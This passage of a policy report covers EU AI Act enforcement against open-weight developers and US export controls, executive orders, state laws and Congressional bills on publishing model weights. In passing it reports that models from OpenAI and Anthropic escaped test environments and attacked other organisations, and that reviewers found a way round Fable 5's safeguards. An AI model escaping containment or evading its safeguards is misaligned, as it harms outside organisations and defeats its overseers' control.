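In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission impose interim measures before it opens proceedings, if it makes a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. This may be the Commission's most useful power over open weights, since it is the only one that could take effect before the upload. But the Commission would have to know that the upload was coming. Developers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission in advance, but a developer could ignore this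 duty.

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission's powers began. It uploaded the weights of K3.1 Pro twelve days after launching the model, and by then the Commission could have ordered Moonshot to wait. No such order has become public.

### How large a fine

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules on models, fails to answer a request or answers it misleadingly, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores a measure. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the ceiling:

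maximum fine = €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher

Three per cent of turnover equals €15 million at a turnover of €500 million, and the higher of the two amounts is the maximum fine. A start-up that sells €20 million a year of hosted access could be fined up to €15 million, three quarters of its annual sales, because 3 per cent of its turnover is only €600,000. For a group with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is €3 billion, or about eleven days of sales.

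The ceiling is therefore much harsher on small developers. When the Act fines companies that sell AI products, a small company faces the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 has no such relief. It does require fines to be proportionate and to reflect the gravity and duration of the breach, so a start-up that forgot its training-data summary would probably pay far less than €15 million. The Commission must also take into account any commitments the developer made under the Code of Practice.

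Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing. If the Commission then imposes a fine, the developer can challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Withdrawing a file that others have copied

The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems, which are finished products, but also uses the words for models. Withdrawing a system means stopping its further supply. Recalling it means getting it back from the organisations that use it, or having it taken out of service or disabled.

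Withdrawal works fairly well for open weights. The developer would have to take the files down from its own Hugging Face page and stop selling hosted access to Europeans, and it could do both in an afternoon. But it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded, because it could do little more than publish a notice asking them to stop using those copies.

The Commission addresses its request to the provider, so the request doesn't directly bind anyone else who uploads the file again. Hosting companies and repositories can also control access to the file, but they are covered by separate law. The Commission couldn't easily fine a developer for failing to do something impossible, because Article 101 requires intent or negligence. It could still fine the developer for an earlier breach, such as publishing a model with systemic risk without assessing it first, so in practice the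 threat of a fine mainly has to influence what developers do before release.

A Commission order to withdraw a model from the market would still have some effect after people had downloaded it. Banks and public offices would probably stop using the model, even if nobody made them delete it, but people who wanted it for an attack would keep their copies.

### A developer with no office in Europe

Courts generally don't enforce another jurisdiction's regulatory fines, so the Commission's ability to collect one depends on what the developer has, or hopes to have, in Europe. Alibaba, which develops the open Qwen models, has a good deal to lose. Siemens has expanded its partnership with Alibaba's cloud business and is building Qwen into its product-design software, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. A small laboratory that earns its money in China and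 releases its weights under the MIT licence has almost nothing at stake in Europe.

Because the maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, it can also exceed everything a developer earns in Europe. A company with €2 million of European sales would be better off refusing to pay a €15 million fine and leaving the market. Moonshot is somewhere between these cases, because any European hosts that sign the agreement required by K3's licence give it European income that it would not want to lose.

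In January 2025, Italy acted against DeepSeek under data protection law. Its data protection authority asked the company how it handled users' personal data, and DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the weights of DeepSeek's models remained available to download.

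### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* had already reported the requests on 26 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received a request.

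Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that about ten developers of the most advanced models received requests about safety, and about twenty companies received requests about copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The safety questions covered security, outside evaluations, and how developers monitor a model once it is on the market. The last of these is hard to answer well when the model runs on other people's machines. According to Mondaq, the copyright questions went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. The open-source exemption does not cover those questions.

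It is unclear whether the recipients had to answer. Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative for developers, notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company may decline to answer a simple request for AI products. But Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request for general-purpose models, so ignoring the letters would have been risky.

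The Commission at first refused to name the companies it had asked for information, or their countries, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, as dpa reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She did not name the Chinese firms. Most leading Chinese laboratories publish weights, so at least one request very likely went to an open-weight developer, but no official has said so. It is not publicly known whether Moonshot received a request.

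The steps since then concern closed models. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for more detail in the autumn, including how many incidents there were and whether they affected the EU. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission has not announced a fine or a withdrawal for any model, open or closed.

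Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, wrote to EU leaders asking the Commission to use its full range of powers, up to removing models from the market. In the letter, which Uuk also summarises, they ask the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare, for example about the compute they used. This matters for a model like K3, whose estimated training compute is close to the threshold for systemic risk, because only Moonshot knows how many tokens K3 was trained on, although its parameter count is public.

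### Who signed the Code of Practice

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have all signed the Code, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Full signatories including Mistral, Google and OpenAI publish weights, so the Code is evidently compatible with open release, at least for models below the top tier.

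Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quotes a statement by its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan: "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI." He argued that the Code goes far beyond the Act. Refusing to sign is legal, but Meta must still meet its duties under the Act.

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included no Chinese laboratories. Unlike Meta, they had not publicly refused to sign. People sometimes confuse this Code with a newer one on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations have signed. Huxiu reports that Meta has signed the newer code but the Chinese model developers have not.

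### Do the rules keep open models out of Europe?

Some developers have excluded Europeans from open releases. Meta, the clearest case, excluded them from the image-processing models of Llama 3.2 in September 2024 and from all of Llama 4 in April 2025. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built on these models. In the summer of 2024, Meta said it was holding back because of the "unpredictable" European regulatory environment. Its main complaint then was about data protection law and the use of Europeans' posts for training. Both exclusions also came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied.

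The Chinese company Tencent went further in late 2024, when it released its Hunyuan-Large model under a licence that did not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Tencent gave no reason in the licence, but the AI Act cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not apply in the United Kingdom.

The counter-examples are more numerous and more recent. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence on 5 August 2025, three days after the duties began, and did not exclude Europe. Moonshot's licence for K3 grants its rights to everyone. European companies are also adopting open models, particularly Chinese ones. The Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% by moving to DeepSeek-V3, according to Huxiu, and LB.ua reports that a leading German technology company announced in October 2026 that it was dropping Mistral for Chinese open models. The most abrupt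 loss of access in 2026 came in June, when the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's best models and Fable 5, a closed model, went offline worldwide for a short time.

European law as a whole has deprived Europeans of a few open models, but nobody has shown that the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have kept out a major one. That could change once the Commission fines an open developer. The easiest response for other developers would be to copy Meta's clause. Europeans could still find the file online but would have no licence to use it.

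## What does US law say about publishing weights today?

As of December 2026, no US federal law forbids developers from publishing a model's weights or requires them to get a licence first. Developers also don't have to notify the federal government or give any federal agency a training-data summary or risk assessment, however much compute they used. Bills in Congress would change this, and a few states require developers of the very largest models to disclose some information.

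Narrow exceptions apply to unusual models. For example, classified information stays classified when somebody trains a model on it, and arms-export law has its own rules on technical data for weapons.

### Why export controls leave published weights alone

Export controls are the closest US law comes to a general restriction on publishing weights. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers technology and information as well as goods (Cremean, 2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States. Posting weights where anyone in Beijing can download them would seem to be a clear case of export.

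However, the regulations do not apply to information and software that someone has "published". Section 734.7 defines this as making it available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination, and posting it on a public website is enough. The exclusion is much older than large language models and lets people publish textbooks, conference papers and open-source software without asking the government.

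This test is easier to pass than the European one. Kimi K3's licence probably fails the European test, but it lets anyone redistribute the file, so an American model on the same terms would probably count as published. If a developer gave weights only to approved researchers and forbade them to share copies, the weights would probably not count as published. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) notes that whether an open-weight model is excluded from the controls depends on its licence.

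The Commerce Department wrote the exclusion and could amend it. The department already makes exceptions for some encryption software and, since 2020, for files posted online that let a computer-controlled machine make a gun. A similar exception for model weights would almost certainly be challenged in court.

### The diffusion rule

Commerce once wrote an export control on weights. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It mainly limited where companies could send advanced chips. It also created a category, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Exporting such weights to any country would require a licence, which BIS would normally refuse for countries outside a list of close allies.

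In the rule's abstract, BIS describes this as a control on "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". According to Mondaq, 4E091 excluded:

- weights that someone had published
- closed weights built on a published model, if the further training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher
- closed weights of a model less powerful than the most powerful published one, measured by training operations

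Under the last exclusion, one company's open release could have freed another company's closed model from control. If Meta had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a competitor could have exported any closed model trained with fewer operations. The EU's Code of Practice relaxes its security duties on similar reasoning. It has a similar weakness, because a closed model trained with less compute could still be better at cyberattack.

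BIS believed that no existing model met the criteria when it issued the rule, so the control was a precaution. A company would have needed a licence to send a very powerful model to one customer in India, but not to publish its weights for anyone in the world to download.

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the exclusion for published weights is a serious flaw because it left most open-source development outside a system of controls designed to slow China down. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, opposes export controls on open models because they would be porous and could reduce American influence. It proposes deciding how to release each model according to its risks instead. The practical reason for the exclusion, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos*, is that nobody can contain a model's distribution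 after publication. That is a good reason not to control weights that are already public, but a weaker reason to let a developer publish a new and more dangerous model.

The rule never really took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with parts of it, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The formal repeal came eighteen months later, in a new rule on remote access to advanced chips that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS (2026) presents the new rule as a measure on chips and servers, so the repeal should leave the export regulations without a category written for model weights.

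### Two presidents decide against restrictions

President Biden's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency, published the resulting report on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model.

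NTIA looked at "marginal risk", meaning the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing tools. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with warning signs chosen in advance, and restrict releases if the evidence became strong enough.

President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, but the government still does some of what NTIA recommended. CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 with its British counterpart provides the kind of evidence NTIA wanted. No agency has taken the next step of publishing a level of capability at which it would try to stop an open release.

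The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages American developers to publish weights but leaves the choice to them. The plan's reasons are partly commercial, since start-ups can adapt open models without depending on one supplier, and partly geopolitical, since widely used open models could become global standards. It proposes better access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and help for small businesses that want to adopt open models. The plan is a statement of policy, so it gives developers no legal right to publish.

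By the spring of 2026, closed models had become much better at cyberattacks, and some officials were publicly comparing their oversight plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. In May, Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for the first version of an executive order because he disliked the text. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* quotes him as saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that both the May draft and the final order ruled out a licensing system.

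Trump signed the final version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It sets up voluntary testing. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models.

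Section 3(c) gives open developers limited protection because it means only that the order itself creates no licensing power. Another law might already provide one, and section 5(a) leaves agencies' existing legal authority unchanged.

The administration then exempted American open-weight models even from the voluntary tests. It discussed the details with AI companies on 4 August 2026. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would be tested. An open-weight model might still face review later if its capabilities jumped, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

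This seems backwards, because a developer can repair or withdraw a closed model after release but not an open one. It was probably done because American open models were well behind the best closed ones and the administration wanted more open models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. That position seems easier to defend, because a test before release costs a large company little and is the only kind that can affect the decision to publish.

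The government has not published the testing framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system and notes that it is unclear which models the framework covers. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping a voluntary review would be risky. That gives closed developers good reason to take part, but open developers are under no comparable pressure.

Two later documents also do not restrict the publication of weights. The White House's August list of 15 critical technologies omits open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). In September, six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Five of the six have published weights: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which merged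 with the Grok developer xAI in February 2026. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

### The directive against Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after the June order, Commerce relied on existing law to restrict access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two closed models that Anthropic had launched three days earlier. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

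Anthropic could not check the nationality of every user at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026).

The government gave no official public explanation. The apparent reason, according to Cyber Security News (2026), was that Amazon executives and NSA reviewers had told the government about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked Commerce to lift the restrictions.

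Members of Congress quickly connected the directive to open models. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), dated 18 June, they asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard. By then, Z.ai had already released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, the day after the directive. Graylin and Rosenwasser call that release a response to American policy, but Z.ai must have trained the model long before, so the directive affected at most the timing and marketing of the release.

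Commerce lifted the licence requirement in stages. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 18 days after imposing it. Fable 5 became available again the next day with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the measure and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

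Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) shows that the letter's legal basis was weak in several places. Commerce cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation against exports that foreign military intelligence might use. The regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreigner. Commerce also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software did not count as an export. A bill to give BIS power over remote access was still pending in Congress, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

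An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The withdrawal removed the immediate reason for a court to decide the case.

### Could Commerce stop an open release the same way?

Doubts about whether remote access counts as an export would not help an open developer much, because when someone abroad downloads weights, the file itself crosses the border. The Commerce Department would still have to show that weights are technology under the export rules and that the exclusion for published information does not apply.

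The timing of Commerce's letter would then matter most. If Nvidia announced that it would publish a powerful model and Commerce sent the letter the day before release, Commerce could argue that the weights were not yet published and that uploading them would export them to every country at once. Nvidia could reply that the exclusion exists so that people can publish without permission, and would be worthless if Commerce could block publication. Nvidia seems to have the better argument, but no court has decided the question for weights.

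Nvidia has another argument under the statute. Commerce cannot use the section on emerging technologies to control "informational materials", such as publications and films, that an older sanctions law protects. It is unclear whether a file of model weights counts as informational material.

The June order would not settle the dispute, because section 3(c) limits only the powers that the order creates. A developer could still cite it as evidence of the president's policy.

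The directive is a plausible threat to an American developer in the days before a release, but hardly any threat to someone who downloads the model afterwards. Once the weights are public, the exclusion plainly applies. An "is informed" letter also binds only the company that receives it, and thousands of other people may already have copies.

### Are weights speech?

Even a clear licensing law from Congress would have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon and required a licence to export it.

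Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A district court held the following year that source code, the text programmers write, is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed two to one. It found that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning officials could stop speech before it happened. The officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and applicants had no adequate way to challenge a refusal in court.

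The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion in Bernstein's case so that more judges could rehear it, and the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000 before they ruled. The case is therefore not settled law, though people often cite it that way. *Junger v. Daley*, which the Sixth Circuit decided later that year, is a stronger precedent. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But it did not strike down the export rules, and it sent the case back to the lower court because the rules had changed.

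A developer could argue that weights deserve the same protection. They are information, and researchers publish them to share results and let others check their work. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit extended some protection to object code, the version of a program that machines run and people can hardly read. A system of unpublished letters would have much the same faults the panel found in Bernstein's case. The White House itself has said that government oversight of models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", in a post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

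The main argument against treating weights as speech is that nobody writes them to express anything. An algorithm produces them, and a programmer can't learn an idea by reading trillions of numbers, as one could by reading Bernstein's program. The reasoning in *Junger* therefore does not apply easily to weights. Some researchers do learn a great deal from studying weights, but they need software to do it, and most people download a model to run it.

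Even if courts treat weights as speech, the government may still be able to restrict their publication. In *Corley*, the court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. Courts generally uphold a rule of this kind if it serves an important interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. A law against publishing models that can hack into hospitals would have a fair chance under this test, especially with clear thresholds, short deadlines and a right of appeal. A law that banned models for the political opinions they express would have almost no chance, because it would target ideas.

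A foreign developer such as Moonshot, in Beijing, could not easily bring such a case, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Americans who want to download its models might be able to, since the Court recognised in 1965 that they have a right to receive publications from abroad.

### California, New York and Illinois

The states have gone further than the federal government, though none of the three has set up a licensing system for open weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a report on a new model when they deploy it, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. The law has no open-source exemption, and it counts making a model available for others to copy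 or modify as deployment, so uploading weights triggers these duties.

The framework must explain how the developer secures its unreleased weights. As under the EU's Code, that protection ends when the weights are published. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Developers do not need California's permission for a release.

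New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. The version legislators first passed would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state removed that ban before the law took effect. The Illinois legislature passed a bill, SB 315, in May 2026. Its requirements include incident reporting, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

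Few open-weight models are large enough yet for California's law to apply to them. Kimi K3 probably took between 1 and 2 × 10^25 operations to train, at most about a fifth of the law's threshold of 10^26. Because the model has 104 billion active parameters, Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, around ten times as many as it used for K2. A model can therefore probably be large enough for the EU's heaviest duties but too small for California's law.

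## Which US proposals would stop a developer from publishing weights?

None of the main proposals in Congress would ban open-weight models as a class. Several would make developers test their largest models before release, and several would let the government stop a release that it considers too dangerous. Either kind of rule could still keep a particular open model from coming out, so it helps to keep three restrictions apart:

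- **A ban on all open weights** would forbid publication however weak or safe the model was. No proposal discussed here does this.
- **A ban above a danger line** forbids the release of models that could cause some defined harm, or lets officials block such models one at a time. It applies to closed models as well.
- **A duty to test** makes the developer submit a model for examination before releasing it. The developer may still be free to publish after a bad result.

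The table compares six proposals. The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft are not public, so their rows rest on press and law-firm accounts.

| Proposal | Models covered | Act forbidden | Approval needed | Penalty | Status in December 2026 | Could an open release comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Over 10^26 operations | Release without taking part in federal tests | No | At least $1 million a day | In Senate committee since September 2025 | Yes |
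| American AI Security Act | Powerful models, under rules Commerce would write | Release before a National Security Agency (NSA) review | In effect, unless the review is late | None reported | In House committees since November 2026 | Depends on what the NSA recommends |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Over 10^26 operations | Release without a public report; defying an emergency order | No, but Commerce can suspend a release | Up to $1 million a day for reporting failures; up to $10 million a day, or prison, for defying an order | In House committees since July 2026; redraft under way | Yes, unless Commerce finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
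| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Release of a model the government has blocked | No, but the government can block | None reported | No text published by mid-September | Probably, unless blocked |
| Anthropic's draft | Very large models from the biggest developers | Release without tests and reports; defying a court order | No, but a judge can halt a model | None reported | Private draft, pitched in October | Probably, unless a judge halts it |
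| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence; other advanced AI during a pause | Development and deployment | Yes, through a new agency's review | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Announced in September as forthcoming | Never for superintelligence; otherwise only under the agency's rules |

An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024, would have created a federal AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. It lapsed without becoming law.

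### A duty to take part in tests

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the simplest of the bills in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California's law. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department asked for, including code, training data and weights. Nobody could "deploy" a covered model without doing so, and the bill defines deployment to include releasing an open-source system. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

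However, the developer wouldn't have to pass the tests. The department would test for dangers such as loss of control or use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, and would send the developer a report on the risks it found. The bill doesn't require an official to approve the release or make the developer wait for the tests to finish. A developer that had joined the programme and answered every request could apparently publish its weights whatever risks the department found. The programme is meant to collect evidence for Congress. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system, and it would have to consider licensing as an option, so the bill could lead to a licensing law.

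The text is less clear about people who build on an open model. It covers anyone who, for commercial use, "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a system above the threshold, but it does not define substantial modification. If Meta published a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and a ten-person company retrained it to give tax advice, that company might also have to join the federal programme or face the same minimum fine. Under the EU's guidelines, the company would normally take on a provider's duties only if the retraining used more than a third of the original compute. A better definition would fix this, but as written the bill might deter people from adapting a very large open model more than it deters the developer from publishing one.

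By June 2026 the bill had two cosponsors and had not moved since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, according to *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a page on the bill-tracking site LegisLetter.

### A review with conditions attached

The American AI Security Act comes closer to requiring permission. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced it in the House on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the review. A developer would give the NSA access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans before the model's first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or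 help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model.

If the government misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead. This protects the developer, because an agency with no deadline could block a model by never finishing the review.

Under this bill, a developer that sells hosted access before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did for eleven days with Kimi K3, might have to go through review twice, because the NSA could treat publication as a substantial modification. The developer could probably avoid the second wait by submitting its plans for both hosted access and publication at the start.

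Gottheimer denies that he wants to stop AI development. In New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, he says the aim is to deploy AI safely and win the race "the right way". He also argues that private testing organisations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. His argument is plausible for weapons-related testing, because the people who know what to test for often cannot discuss it.

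### Powers to stop a dangerous release

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill is the most detailed of the proposals and the only one that deals at length with what happens to copies and derivative models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report by the time they deploy it, covering the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any risk assessments. The bill gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification that can require a new report. A company that has sold hosted access for months would therefore usually have to reassess the model before publishing its weights. This seems right,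 because publication changes the risk even if the model stays the same.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes additional requirements for richer developers. Those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and have more than $50 million in revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly audit. Those with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue must also hire a licensed outside evaluator to report at least every six months on whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

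None of this requires approval, but section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, commit an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the Secretary can issue one without warning if there is no time for a hearing. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. The penalty for defying an order is up to $10 million per violation per day,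 and a person who wilfully defies one faces up to ten years in prison.

The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use an export-control letter for that purpose, as it may have done with Anthropic in June.

An order could come too late to stop the release of open weights, because a developer may publish its report on the day of release, and Commerce might first hear about the model when the weights are already online. Outside evaluators would see the richest developers' models earlier and would have to alert Commerce within 72 hours if they found an imminent catastrophic risk, but a company that has spent $2 billion in three years would not need such an evaluator. An order issued after the upload could still make the developer take down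 its own files. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them, which would not normally include a stranger who had downloaded a copy. The order would also cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the original's outputs, but it would still bind only the same people.

The bill also partly addresses the argument that a release changes little when a comparable open model is already public. Dangerous information doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people can find it elsewhere, such as in a textbook, but its availability from another foundation model isn't enough. The part of the definition on weapons is looser because it mentions only assistance "that is not publicly available". A developer could try to argue that a rival's open model already makes such assistance publicly available.

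Trahan was rewriting the bill in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would override only less strict state laws, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audits where AI systems help build their successors. None of the reported changes concerns open weights.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, has been negotiating an AI bill with Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that developers would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power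 the government would have or who would run the tests. A duty of care could matter a great deal for open weights, because a court might ask whether publishing them was itself a careless design choice.

### What Anthropic wants

Anthropic does not publish the weights of any of its Claude models. In a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should have legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the framework he published with the essay to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft. Under the framework, the institute writes, the government could "block or reverse" a deployment that failed. OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, did not let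 the evaluator block anything.

By October, Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that developers would have to test their models, publish findings and submit to periodic outside evaluation. They could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The government could stop a release only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge to block the release.

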